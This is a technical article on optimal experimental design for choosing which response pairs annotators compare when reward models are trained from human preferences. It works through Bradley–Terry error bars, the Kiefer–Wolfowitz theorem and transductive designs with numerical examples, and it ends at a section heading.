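# G-optimal and transductive designs for learning rewards from comparisons

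## Reward differences, comparison queries and designs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and label the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, to these labels, and then train the language model to write responses with high scores. Each label takes an annotator's time, so developers can pay for only a fraction of the possible labels. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, say datasets usually have 1,000 to 100,000 prompts, with one or a few dozen responses to each. A dozen responses make 66 pairs, so 10,000 such prompts give 660,000 possible comparisons. In practice, developers mostly pick two responses per prompt at random for annotators to compare.

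A reward model trained on comparisons estimates some reward differences more precisely than others, depending on which comparisons it was trained on. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics with roots around 1960, treats the choice of comparisons as an optimisation problem. Before collecting any labels, the designer calculates how precise the estimates would be under each way of dividing the labels among the possible comparisons, and picks the best division. Which division is best depends on which reward differences ought to be precise, and that choice is much less settled than the mathematics.

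### A linear reward and the choices it predicts

Most of the theory starts from a simplified, linear reward model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) writes the reward of response a to prompt x as θᵀφ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a known list of numbers, the features of the response, and θ is an unknown list of weights. For a language model, the features are usually the network's output with its last layer removed, so learning θ amounts to refitting that layer. Real reward models, including the one behind InstructGPT (OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model), keep training the features as well, so the linear model only approximates them. The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* handles a nonlinear reward by linearising it around the current fit, using the derivatives of the score with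 respect to the weights as the features.

The link from rewards to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Write z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′) for the *difference vector* of two responses to the same prompt. The reward gap between them is θᵀz, and the probability that an annotator prefers a to a′ is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀz)).

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A gap of a given size always means the same odds, so rewards have a natural unit here.

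Only the gap enters the formula. Add 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and no choice probability changes, so no quantity of labels could reveal the shift. Zhu and colleagues give a two-response example. The features are (1, 1) and (1, 0), the difference vector is (0, 1), and the first weight drops out of every label. It could be anything. In general, labels identify θᵀv only when v is a combination of difference vectors that annotators have compared. This costs nothing if the aim is to choose among responses to one prompt, because a constant that all of them share cannot alter the choice. It does mean that comparisons within prompts cannot fix an absolute level for each prompt. (Zhu and colleagues note that their results carry over to comparisons across prompts, which could supply the missing levels, but RLHF pipelines rarely ask for them.)

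### From labels to an error bar

Developers usually fit θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The resulting loss is convex, so standard algorithms find its minimum. The fit can fail only when labels are scarce. If one response has won every comparison it took part in, the likelihood keeps rising as its reward grows, and the weights diverge unless the developer bounds or penalises them.

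How wrong the fit is likely to be follows from a short calculation. Let yᵢ be 1 if the annotator preferred the first response in comparison i and 0 otherwise. At the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, the surprises yᵢ − pᵢ, each multiplied by its difference vector zᵢ, sum to zero. Expanding that condition around the true weights θ* gives

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ ≈ H (θ̂ − θ*), with H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where the pᵢ are now the true probabilities. The left side is pure noise. Its mean is zero and its covariance is H, because a yes-or-no label has variance p(1 − p). Multiplying through by H⁻¹ shows that θ̂ − θ* has covariance of about H⁻¹.

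The factor p(1 − p) is the *Fisher weight* of a label, the information that the label carries about the size of the reward gap. It peaks at 1/4 when the annotator is equally likely to choose either option, falls to about 0.1 at a reward gap of 2, and is below 0.01 when the answer is so obvious that 99% of annotators would agree.

Now suppose a developer has n labels to spend and gives each pair z a share λ(z) of them, with the shares summing to 1. That list of shares is a *design*. Its *information matrix* is

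M(λ) = Σ λ(z) zzᵀ,

and if every pair has the same Fisher weight w, then H = n·w·M(λ). For any reward difference vᵀθ of interest, it follows that

standard error ≈ √( vᵀM(λ)⁻¹v / n ) × 1/√w.

The quantity vᵀM(λ)⁻¹v is the *prediction variance* of v, and it is the only part of the formula that depends on the design. Suppose there are two features, and nine tenths of the labels go to the difference vector (1, 0) and one tenth to (0, 1). The prediction variance is then about 1.1 for the first direction and 10 for the second, so estimating the second to the same precision takes nine times as many labels in total. The term 1/√w is a noise factor that equals 2 when both options in every comparison are equally likely to be preferred.

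The true Fisher weights differ from pair to pair and depend on the unknown rewards. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, put estimated weights inside the sum and update them as labels arrive. A design that must be ready before the first label has no such estimates, so it uses the plain M(λ).

A standard error becomes a guarantee when it is multiplied by a confidence factor. In large samples, this factor is 1.96 for a 95% interval around one target. Guarantees for finite samples have larger factors, whose size depends on how many targets the guarantee must cover. For a single v chosen in advance, the factor grows like √log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the whole weight vector, which covers every v at once. Their factor grows like √(d + log(1/δ)), where the *dimension*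 d is the number of independent directions among the difference vectors. Scheid and colleagues use this second kind of bound when they split the error on a target into the error of the weights and the prediction variance. They then choose the design to shrink the largest prediction variance.

### Questions asked and differences wanted

The design problem involves two sets of response pairs. The *query pool* contains the pairs that the developer can ask annotators about, and its difference vectors are the z's in M(λ). The *target set* contains the pairs whose reward differences the developer wants to know precisely, and its difference vectors are the v's in vᵀM(λ)⁻¹v. Much of the literature uses one set as both. Scheid and colleagues do this, and *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) likewise minimises the largest error over the same lists of items that people may be asked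 to rank.

The pairs that annotators compare can differ from the pairs whose reward differences matter. Annotators can judge only text that already exists, while the reward model will later score text written by a newly trained model. A developer may also care about a few pairs far more than the rest, or have good reason to ask annotators about pairs that matter little in themselves.

Das and colleagues construct a small example in which the labels don't determine the reward difference for one target. Almost every prompt has the difference vector (1, 0), one odd prompt has (−0.5, 0.87), and the true weights point along (0.5, 0.87), so the better response leads by the same margin on every prompt. A developer who samples prompts at random, with far fewer labels than prompts, will probably never draw the odd one. If every label then favours the better response, the fit puts all its weight on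 the first feature, which ranks the common prompts correctly and the odd prompt backwards. The information matrix M(λ) has no information in the second direction, so the prediction variance of the odd pair is infinite. Das and colleagues built the example to make random sampling fail, and the failure affects only one prompt among many. It counts as severe because they score a method by its worst prompt, but the same problem can arise whenever the labelled pairs leave out a direction that a target depends on.

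Labels can also determine a reward difference that no annotator judged. For example, comparisons of A with B and of B with C give estimates of two differences, which add up to an estimate of A minus C. A target difference therefore needs no labels of its own if it is a linear combination of the differences that were compared.

With the two sets apart, the main designs are easy to state:

- A *G-optimal design* minimises the largest prediction variance over the query pool itself.
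- A *D-optimal design* maximises the determinant of M(λ), which minimises the volume of the confidence region for θ.
- A *transductive design* minimises the largest prediction variance over a target set that may differ from the query pool. (The bandit literature, which studies how to choose among options by sampling them, has the name XY-design for it.)

The *design value* ρ(T) is the smallest worst-case variance that any design can achieve on a target set T. A design is G-optimal if and only if it is D-optimal, by a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz.

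### Nine responses to one prompt

As an example, suppose one prompt has nine responses, and each response has its own free reward, unrelated to the others. The feature vector of response i is then eᵢ, with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the difference vector of responses i and j is eᵢ − eⱼ. There are 36 pairs. Adding the same constant to all nine rewards leaves every reward difference unchanged, so the dimension is d = 8, and the inverse of M(λ) applies only within the eight-dimensional space spanned by the difference vectors.

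Suppose also that the nine responses are nearly tied, so that every label has a Fisher weight of about 1/4. Even if the best and worst responses differ by 0.5 in reward, the least informative pair has weight 0.235, so treating all the weights as 1/4 understates the number of labels needed by at most 6%.

With free rewards, M(λ) is the Laplacian of an electrical network. The nine responses are its terminals, and a resistor joins every two responses that annotators compare, with conductance (the reciprocal of resistance) equal to that pair's share of the labels. If one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j, the terminal voltages u satisfy M(λ)u = eᵢ − eⱼ, so the voltage drop from i to j is (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀM(λ)⁻¹(eᵢ − eⱼ). This drop is called the *effective resistance* between i and j, and it equals the pair's prediction variance. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) derive this in *Bradley-Terry model under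 general comparison graphs* and show that, under suitable conditions on a growing network, the error on a pair is approximately normal, with variance equal to the effective resistance when each conductance is the number of labels multiplied by their Fisher weights.

Earlier error bounds for this model mostly relied on the spectral gap, a single number for how well connected the whole network is. According to *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023), those bounds fail to capture the correct error rates, and earlier work identified effective resistance as the right quantity. As part of that work, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that once each compared pair has enough labels, the error scales with the square root of the network's resistance. Their lower bound matches up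 to logarithmic factors, so no other estimator could do much better.

Resistances in series add, and conductances in parallel add, so computing prediction variances in a small network takes no matrix algebra. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, with half the labels on A–B and half on B–C. Each link has conductance 1/2 and resistance 2, so the prediction variance of A–C is 2 + 2 = 4.

To convert variances into labels, set the Fisher weight to 1/4 in the standard-error formula and solve for n:

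n = 4 × variance / (standard error)².

The examples use a standard error of 0.2 as a common target. An error of 0.2 changes the prediction for a true toss-up from 50% to 55%, and the 95% interval of about ±0.4 corresponds to roughly 40% to 60%. At this target, n is 100 times the prediction variance, so the A–C difference above needs 400 labels, and A–B and B–C, with variance 2 each, need 200.

If half of the B–C labels move to A–C, the direct A–C link has resistance 4 and the detour through B has resistance 2 + 4 = 6, which gives 2.4 in parallel. The A–C difference then needs 240 labels instead of 400, and the B–C difference needs 240 instead of 200. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) states the general rule that an additional comparison never raises any effective resistance. But a design's shares sum to 1, so strengthening one link weakens another, and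 whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the target set.

These label counts come from the large-sample approximation, and a rigorous guarantee would require many more labels. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, quote a finite-sample bound for one fixed target that multiplies the standard error by 2.4 and by a logarithmic term. If annotators see all 36 pairs and the permitted chance of failure is 5%, the combined factor is about 6.5, compared with 1.96 for the normal approximation. The bound also holds only once the standard error on every pair asked is below about 0.03, which takes more than fifty times as many labels as a standard error of 0.2. Since nearly the same factor multiplies all the counts, they are more useful for comparing designs than for guaranteeing the accuracy of any one design. Both the bound and the resistance formula also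 assume that questions are chosen without looking at the answers. If early answers influence later questions, the distribution of the estimate changes and the formula no longer describes it exactly.

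## Why the D-optimal design also minimises the worst error

It isn't obvious that the design with the smallest confidence region for θ should also have the smallest worst error over the query pool. A region can have a tiny volume and still be very long in one direction, like a needle, and a pair whose difference vector points that way would have a large error. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that the design with the smallest region never has this defect on the pairs in its own pool. For a design λ, they showed that three conditions are equivalent:

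- λ maximises the determinant of M(λ).
- λ minimises the largest prediction variance over the query pool.
- The largest prediction variance over the query pool equals d.

When the target set is the query pool, the design value ρ equals the dimension d. If all the pairs are near ties, a standard error of 0.2 on every pair takes 100d labels, whether the pool has fifty pairs or a million. That is 800 labels when d is 8, and about 410,000 for a reward model with 4,096 features.

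Part of the result is much older. Smith (1918), in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values of an Observed Polynomial Function*, asked where along a range an experimenter should take N measurements to fit a polynomial so that the highest standard error anywhere in the range is as low as possible. For a polynomial of degree k and measurements with variance σ², she proved that the squared standard errors at the measured points always average σ²(k + 1)/N, so the maximum can't be lower than that. For each degree up to six, she found an arrangement of k + 1 equal groups of measurements that reaches this bound. For a straight line, half the measurements go at each end of the range. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem covers arbitrary features and adds the link to the determinant.

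### The proof

Smith's averaging argument carries over to comparisons in one line. The prediction variance zᵀM⁻¹z equals the trace of M⁻¹zzᵀ, where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Weighting each pair by its share of the labels gives

Σ λ(z) zᵀM⁻¹z = trace(M⁻¹ Σ λ(z) zzᵀ) = trace(M⁻¹M) = d.

The average variance is d for every design with an invertible M. A maximum can't be below an average, so no design has a largest variance below d.

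Next, suppose the designer moves a small fraction α of the labels to one pair z and takes them from all the pairs in proportion to their shares. The information matrix becomes (1 − α)M + αzzᵀ. The logarithm of its determinant changes, at α = 0, at the rate

trace(M⁻¹(zzᵀ − M)) = zᵀM⁻¹z − d.

Extra labels on a pair with variance above d would raise the determinant. When the determinant is at its maximum, no such pair exists, so every variance is at most d. Since the average is d, the largest variance is exactly d, and no design can make it smaller. Every D-optimal design is therefore G-optimal.

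The converse, that every G-optimal design is also D-optimal, relies on log det being concave. Along the line between two designs, a change of coordinates makes both information matrices diagonal, and log det becomes a constant plus a sum of terms log(1 − α + αbᵢ), each concave in α. The largest variance of any G-optimal design must be d, because the D-optimal design achieves d. Moving labels towards any pair therefore does not raise the determinant to first order. Since log det is concave, no other design can have a higher determinant, so the G-optimal design is D-optimal.

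Every pair that receives labels under an optimal design has variance exactly d, because the average variance is d and no variance exceeds d. All optimal designs also have the same information matrix M, even when they divide the labels differently, because log det is strictly concave in M.

In the earlier example with two features, the variances of 1.11 and 10, weighted by their shares of the labels, must average to the number of features (0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2). The pair (0, 1) needs more labels because its variance of 10 is above this average. Giving each pair half the labels brings both variances to 2 and raises the determinant from 0.09 to 0.25.

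### The smallest ellipsoid

The theorem also has a geometric form, which *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* uses to motivate its designs. Each pair gives two difference vectors, z and −z, because the order of its two responses is arbitrary, so the pool of difference vectors is symmetric about the origin. For the optimal design, the points x with xᵀM⁻¹x ≤ d form the smallest-volume ellipsoid centred on the origin that contains every difference vector in the pool. The vectors that receive labels lie on its surface.

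If an ellipsoid xᵀA⁻¹x ≤ d covers the cloud, averaging the inequality over any design λ gives trace(A⁻¹M(λ)) ≤ d. The d eigenvalues of A⁻¹M(λ) therefore have an arithmetic mean of at most 1. Their geometric mean is no larger, so det M(λ) ≤ det A. The D-optimal design's own ellipsoid, with A = M(λ), covers the cloud and attains equality. Since an ellipsoid's volume grows with det A, maximising det M(λ) gives the smallest covering ellipsoid.

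In this picture, the labels go to pairs of responses that differ a lot or in unusual ways, because their difference vectors lie at the edge of the cloud. A pair of near-identical responses has a difference vector close to the origin and gets no labels. It doesn't need any, because under a linear model a small difference in features can only produce a small error in the reward difference.

### Finding the design

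A designer could minimise the largest variance directly. The largest variance is a convex function of the shares, but it has kinks where the worst pair changes, and its slope depends only on the current worst pair. Reducing the variance of that pair may increase the variance of another. The log determinant is smooth, and its slopes are the prediction variances of all the pairs, which the designer has to calculate anyway.

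That leads to a simple procedure, a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Compute every variance, find the largest, call it D, and move a fraction

α = (D − d) / (d(D − 1))

of the labels to that pair. This α is the one that raises the determinant most. In the two-feature example D is 10 and d is 2, so α = 8/18. Moving that fraction to (0, 1) leaves exactly half the labels on each pair, which is the optimum after one step. Larger problems take many steps. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, put the time to get within a constant factor of the optimum at roughly proportional to d. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* uses a general-purpose convex solver instead and reports that its running time grows about linearly with the number of questions in the pool.

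The designer can use the third condition to decide when to stop. If the largest variance is 1.05d, another design could use at most about 5% fewer labels to reach the same worst error. Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommended applying the same idea by hand, by guessing the general form of the solution, maximising the determinant within that form, and computing the largest variance to check the result.

An optimal design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, however large the pool is. The matrices zzᵀ lie in the space of symmetric d × d matrices, which has d(d + 1)/2 dimensions. If more pairs than that have labels, some combination of their matrices, with coefficients η(z) that are not all zero, adds up to zero. The coefficients also sum to zero, because every labelled pair has variance d. The designer can therefore add a multiple of η to the shares without changing M or the total, and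 increase that multiple until one share reaches zero. Repeating this removes the surplus pairs.

The shares must be converted to whole numbers of labels. Rounding each one up adds at most one label per pair in the design, or at most 36 labels when d = 8. With 4,096 features the limit is about 8.4 million, more than any annotation budget, so the bound is not useful. Drawing questions at random in proportion to the shares avoids this problem, but the actual counts then match the design only on average.

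### Equal shares for nine responses

For the nine nearly tied responses to one prompt, a natural guess is to spread the labels evenly over all 36 pairs. Each link in the electrical network then has conductance 1/36. When current flows from response i to response j, the other seven responses have the same voltage by symmetry, so no current passes between them. The current flows only through the direct link, with conductance 1/36, and seven two-step paths, with conductance 1/72 each. The total conductance is 9/72 = 1/8, so the prediction variance is 8.

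The dimension is also 8, so by the third condition the guess is optimal, and no other division of the labels would lower the worst error. A standard error of 0.2 on every pair takes 100 × 8 = 800 labels, about 22 per pair, or 828 if each pair gets 23. Estimating each reward difference only from labels on that pair would take 100 labels per pair, or 3,600 in total, for the same precision, because it would ignore the indirect evidence from labels on other pairs.

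The optimal design is also unique in this case. The 36 matrices zzᵀ are linearly independent, because each has its off-diagonal entries in its own position, so only one set of shares produces the optimal M. The example uses d(d + 1)/2 = 36 pairs, so the general limit on the number of pairs cannot be lowered.

In a chain design, annotators see only the eight neighbouring pairs, 1–2, 2–3 and so on up to 8–9, and each pair gets an eighth of the labels. Every pair they see has variance 8, as before. But the two ends of the chain are eight links apart, so their difference has variance 64, and estimating it to the required precision would take 6,400 labels. The chain's determinant is about 28 times smaller than that of equal shares, so its confidence region has more than five times the volume. The chain would still be G-optimal if those eight pairs were the whole query pool, because the theorem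 guarantees precision only on the pool, not for targets outside it.

Sampling pairs uniformly at random is nearly optimal here because the problem is so symmetric, but it can do badly when the pool is lopsided. In an example adapted from *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, a pool has 400 prompts with two responses each. The first 399 prompts have the same difference vector, and the last has an independent one. Uniform sampling gives the last prompt 1/400 of the labels and a variance of 400. The optimal design gives each of the two directions half the labels and a variance of 2. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes 40,000 labels with uniform sampling and 200 with the optimal design. Real pools presumably fall between these two cases, and how much a design can improve on random sampling depends on how unevenly the pool covers its directions.

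### Ranked lists and independent draws

Annotators sometimes rank several responses at once. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* extends the theorem to this case by replacing vectors with matrices. For a list of K responses, the difference vectors of all K(K − 1)/2 pairs become the columns of a matrix Aᵢ. A design now gives each list a share of the rankings, and the information matrix is

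M(λ) = Σ λ(i) AᵢAᵢᵀ.

For a list, trace(AᵢᵀM⁻¹Aᵢ) replaces the variance of a single pair. It is the sum of the prediction variances of all the pairs in the list. This sum is also the slope of log det M with respect to the list's share, and its λ-weighted average is again d. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so maximising the determinant is equivalent to minimising the largest of these sums across the lists. The smallest achievable value of that maximum is d, and d(d + 1)/2 lists are enough for an optimal design.

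The list version is more restrictive in one respect, because the designer must choose whole lists and can't drop an uninformative pair while keeping the rest.

The formula for M also counts a ranking of nine responses as 36 comparisons, which overstates its information, because someone who has put A above B and B above C has already settled A against C. Under the Plackett–Luce model, annotators pick a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on, with the rewards setting the odds of each choice as in Bradley–Terry. One ranking of nine tied responses then has the Fisher information of about 12 independent comparisons, so about 65 rankings would give as much information as the 800 comparisons. When responses are nearly tied and lists have equal length, the overcounting multiplies every list's contribution by the same constant, so it affects the forecast of the error but not the optimal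 shares.

The finite-sample guarantee is far weaker, because its bound on the summed squared error of a list grows with the sixth power of K. The paper warns that the bound it starts from may not be tight in K. That warning seems justified, since a longer ranking carries more information about each pair.

Kim and colleagues adapt the theorem to the case where two responses to a prompt are drawn independently from one distribution, so the designer chooses the distribution instead of choosing pairs. They use the comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. For a single prompt, they measure each response's features relative to the average under the distribution, and the smallest worst-case variance is again d. For many prompts, they build one such distribution per prompt and then use a further G-optimal design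 to set the prompts' shares. They prove a bound of d² for the resulting design and leave open whether a better choice of prompt shares would reduce it to the order of d. A design over the pairs themselves keeps the bound at d, but the optimisation is larger because a prompt with 12 responses has 66 shares to set instead of 12.

### When some labels carry less information

The equivalence so far relies on every label having the same Fisher weight. Smith already noticed that when the noise is unequal, the average variance depends on the design, so her lower bound no longer identifies the best arrangement. *On the equivalence of D and G-optimal designs in heteroscedastic models* (Wong, 1995) showed that D- and G-optimal designs then coincide only under very stringent conditions.

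Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair z with Fisher weight w(z) contributes w(z)zzᵀ to the information matrix, exactly as if its difference vector were √w(z) times z. Write M_w(λ) for the sum of these contributions, weighted by the shares. Applying the theorem to the rescaled vectors shows that a design maximises det M_w if and only if

max over the pool of w(z) × zᵀM_w⁻¹z = d.

L. V. White published an extension of the equivalence theorem to nonlinear models in 1973. The squared standard error of the reward difference is now zᵀM_w⁻¹z / n, where M_w already includes the noise factor, and the theorem bounds zᵀM_w⁻¹z by d/w(z). For a tied pair the bound is 4d. For a pair with a reward gap of 4, the Fisher weight is about 0.018 and the bound is about 57d, some 14 times looser, so the standard error can be nearly four times as large. Pairs that receive labels meet their bounds exactly, so these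 larger errors do occur whenever the design includes lopsided pairs.

The weighted D-optimal design instead equalises the error in predicted choice probabilities, relative to the noise in a single label. An error of 0.2 in the reward difference moves the prediction from 50% to 55% when two options have equal rewards, but only from 98.2% to 98.5% when their rewards differ by 4.

The two criteria can differ with only three responses. Suppose A and B have equal reward and C's reward is lower by 4. The problem has two dimensions. The table shows how many labels are needed for a standard error of 0.2 under three ways of dividing the labels.

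| Design | Share on A–B | Share on A–C and on B–C | Labels for A–B | Labels for A–C or B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted D-optimal | 49% | 25% each | 200 | 2,830 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% each | 290 | 2,200 |
| True G-optimal | 10% | 45% each | 850 | 1,790 |

The D-optimal design needs 58% more labels than the G-optimal design to reduce the error on the worst pair to 0.2. Even equal shares, which don't depend on the weights, do better than the D-optimal design on the worst pair. They do worse on the close comparison between A and B, which would matter much more to a developer who only wants to know which response is best.

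A design that uses the weights needs some prior information about the rewards, as *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) explains for this class of models. One option is to guess θ and compute the design that would be optimal if the guess were right. Another is to average the criterion over a prior distribution for θ, which protects against a single bad guess. However, Firth and Hinde (1997), in *On bayesian D-optimum design criteria and the equivalence theorem in non-linear models*, found that some of these averaged criteria are not concave for some priors. The equivalence theorem may then hold only locally, so checking the variances can confirm only that no small change to the design would improve it.

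The simplest option is to ignore the weights and use the plain M(λ), as *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* does. If w_min is the smallest Fisher weight in the pool, then M_w is at least w_min × M, so the unweighted optimal design keeps every zᵀM_w⁻¹z at or below d/w_min. The factor 1/w_min rises from 4 at a tie to about 10 at a reward gap of 2, 57 at a gap of 4 and 405 at a gap of 6. Kim and colleagues limit a similar exponential factor by assuming that the true rewards are bounded. For the nine nearly tied responses, correcting for the weights hardly matters. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* also compares its fixed design with a more adaptive one and reports no empirical benefit from adapting when annotators compared two responses at a time.

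A designer who has good estimates of the weights and wants the worst reward error to be small can still minimise the largest zᵀM_w⁻¹z directly, and the problem remains convex. But its minimum is no longer d, and maximising the determinant no longer solves it, because the information matrix is built from the rescaled vectors √w(z)·z while the targets are the original z. This makes it a transductive design problem, even though the annotators compare exactly the pairs whose reward differences the designer wants to estimate.

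## Designs whose targets differ from the questions asked

Unequal noise separates targets from queries even when the pairs are the same. More often the pairs themselves differ, because annotators can't compare some of the pairs that matter, or because many of the pairs they could compare don't matter. The design value of a target set T is

ρ(T) = min over designs λ of ( max over v in T of vᵀM(λ)⁻¹v ).

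As before, the estimate of a target has infinite variance if the labelled pairs don't cover a direction the target depends on. When all the pairs are near ties, estimating every target with a standard error of at most 0.2 takes 100 × ρ(T) labels, so ρ(T) can be used to compare how many labels different target sets need.

### What fails in the equivalence proof

Kiefer and Wolfowitz's lower bound of d comes from averaging variances over the pairs that annotators compare. If those pairs aren't targets, the targets' variances could all be far below d or far above it.

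Maximising the determinant likewise limits the variance to d only for queries in the pool. A target outside the pool can have a higher variance, and dividing the labels differently among the queries may reduce it.

Suppose there are two features and annotators can compare three pairs, with difference vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.8). The only target is (1, 1), which they can't compare. The D-optimal design gives the three pairs about 30%, 40% and 30% of the labels, and each has variance 2, as the theorem requires. The target has variance 2.4. Giving five sixths of the labels to (1, 0.8) and the rest to (0, 1) lowers that to 1.44, so 144 labels estimate the target as precisely as 240 would under the D-optimal design. The variance of (1, 0) rises from 2 to about 5, but that doesn't matter if nobody needs that difference.

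### One target

The theory of designs for a single target predates the equivalence theorem. Elfving's *Optimum Allocation in Linear Regression Theory* (1952) studies how to estimate one linear combination of two unknowns when each available observation can be repeated as often as needed. It shows that the best allocation uses only two kinds of observation. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* later developed computational procedures for problems where only one regression coefficient matters.

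To derive the modern form of Elfving's result, we write the target as a combination of query vectors, v = Σ c(z) z. The target's reward difference is then the same combination of the queried reward differences. There are usually many such combinations, so we define γ(v) as the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, Σ |c(z)|, among them, or infinity if no combination gives v.

Suppose a designer takes the coefficients with the smallest sum and gives each pair the share |c(z)|/γ(v). Estimating each queried difference from its own labels alone gives it variance 1/λ(z), so the combination has variance

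Σ c(z)²/λ(z) = γ(v) × Σ |c(z)| = γ(v)².

Fitting all the labels jointly can't do worse, so the prediction variance of v is at most γ(v)².

No design does better. For any λ that determines v, set c(z) = λ(z) zᵀM⁻¹v. These coefficients reproduce the target, because Σ λ(z) zzᵀM⁻¹v = v, and they satisfy Σ c(z)²/λ(z) = vᵀM⁻¹v. Since the shares sum to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

vᵀM⁻¹v = Σ c(z)²/λ(z) ≥ (Σ |c(z)|)² ≥ γ(v)².

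A single target therefore has design value γ(v)².

The design can be found geometrically from the smallest convex shape that contains every query vector and its mirror image. A ray from the origin towards v leaves this shape at v/γ(v). This point is a weighted average of query vectors on the boundary (or their mirror images), and the weights are the optimal shares. In the two-feature example, the ray exits at about (0.83, 0.83), five sixths of the way from (0, 1) to (1, 0.8).

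Computing γ(v) means solving a linear programme with d equations, so some optimal solution uses at most d different pairs. This agrees with Elfving's result, which uses two observations for two unknowns. A G-optimal design can need up to d(d + 1)/2 different pairs.

For the nine nearly tied responses to one prompt, γ is the smallest number of askable comparisons that link the two responses in the target pair. If annotators can compare these two directly, γ is 1, all the labels go to that pair, and 100 labels are enough, compared with 800 for estimating all 36 pairs. However, the other 35 pairs then have infinite variance. A developer who wants to avoid this can give half the labels to the target pair and spread the other half evenly over all 36 pairs. The target's variance is then 16/9, which requires 178 labels, and no other pair's variance is above 16. In general, dividing the labels equally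 between two designs at most doubles the variance that either design would give.

Asking about a pair is not always the best way to learn its reward gap. If another askable pair's difference vector points the same way and is twice as long, γ is at most 1/2, and a quarter of the labels are enough. The equal-weight formula overstates this benefit for yes-or-no labels, because a longer difference vector also means a larger reward gap and so a smaller Fisher weight. Among pairs whose difference vectors point the same way, the most informative one has a reward gap of about 2.4.

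The calculation can account for Fisher weights by replacing Σ |c(z)| with Σ |c(z)|/√w(z). Squaring the minimum then gives the single-target variance with the noise factor included. (Elfving also discussed observations with different costs.) This can change which question is best. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 4. Comparing them directly takes about 1,420 labels for a standard error of 0.2. If a third response lies halfway between them, comparing it with each of the two takes about 950 labels in total, because comparisons with a gap of 2 are much less lopsided. This indirect route needs fewer labels once the direct gap exceeds about 3.3, though a designer needs rough estimates of the rewards to know whether it does.

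### Several targets

Machine-learning researchers came to the many-target problem through active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. In *Active Learning via Transductive Experimental Design*, Yu, Bi and Tresp (2006) chose examples for their value in predicting a known set of test cases. Transductive learning aims at particular cases rather than a general rule. Their criterion averages the error over the targets, whereas ρ(T) takes the worst error. In *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019) define the worst-case version for arbitrary target sets and bound it.

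A design for the whole set can't estimate the hardest target better than a design devoted to that target alone, so ρ(T) is at least the largest γ(v)². For an upper bound, use the G-optimal design for the query pool, which keeps the variance of every query at or below d. The square root of the prediction variance obeys the triangle inequality, so

√(vᵀM⁻¹v) ≤ Σ |c(z)| √(zᵀM⁻¹z) ≤ γ(v)√d.

Squaring this and combining it with the lower bound gives

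max γ(v)² ≤ ρ(T) ≤ d × max γ(v)².

Fiez and colleagues prove the upper bound, stated with the reciprocal of γ, and identify the sharper one-target case as Elfving's theorem.

The two bounds differ by a factor of d, and the nine-response example shows that both are attainable. Suppose the developer wants a standard error of 0.2 on all 36 pairs, but annotators can compare only neighbours in a fixed order. Dividing the labels equally among the eight neighbouring pairs takes 6,400 labels, as in the earlier chain design. The difference between the first and last responses can be written only as the sum of all eight neighbour differences, so its γ is 8 and its design value is 64, even if it is the only target. Therefore, no other division of the labels would reduce the 6,400.

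| Pairs that annotators can compare | Largest γ | Lower bound | ρ for all 36 pairs | Upper bound | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in a chain (8 pairs) | 8 | 64 | 64 | 512 | 6,400 |
| The chain with its ends joined (9 pairs) | 4 | 16 | 20 | 128 | 2,000 |
| One response against each of the others (8 pairs) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 1,600 |
| All pairs (36 pairs) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 800 |

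Equal shares are optimal in every row. For the ring and the hub, this follows from symmetry. Rearranging the responses maps each pool onto itself, and averaging a design over these rearrangements can't raise its worst variance, because that variance is convex in the shares.

The chain and the hub have the same number of askable pairs and the same dimension, and each neighbour or hub pair has variance 8 in its own pool. A developer who checked only the G-optimality condition would find them equally good. But the hub needs only a quarter as many labels as the chain, and adding one question to the chain reduces the labels it needs by more than two thirds. When the target set is wider than the query pool, it may therefore be worth making new comparisons possible before optimising the shares.

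A tighter upper bound holds when the targets span only r independent directions. If annotators could compare the targets directly, Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem would give a design over them with worst variance r. The designer can replace each of these hypothetical labels on a target v with γ(v)² real labels, divided as in the single-target design for v. The real labels carry at least as much information in every direction, so ρ(T) is at most r × max γ(v)². For a reward model with 4,096 features, ten askable targets need at most 1,000 labels, compared with about 410,000 for the whole pool.

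### Linear bandits and comparisons

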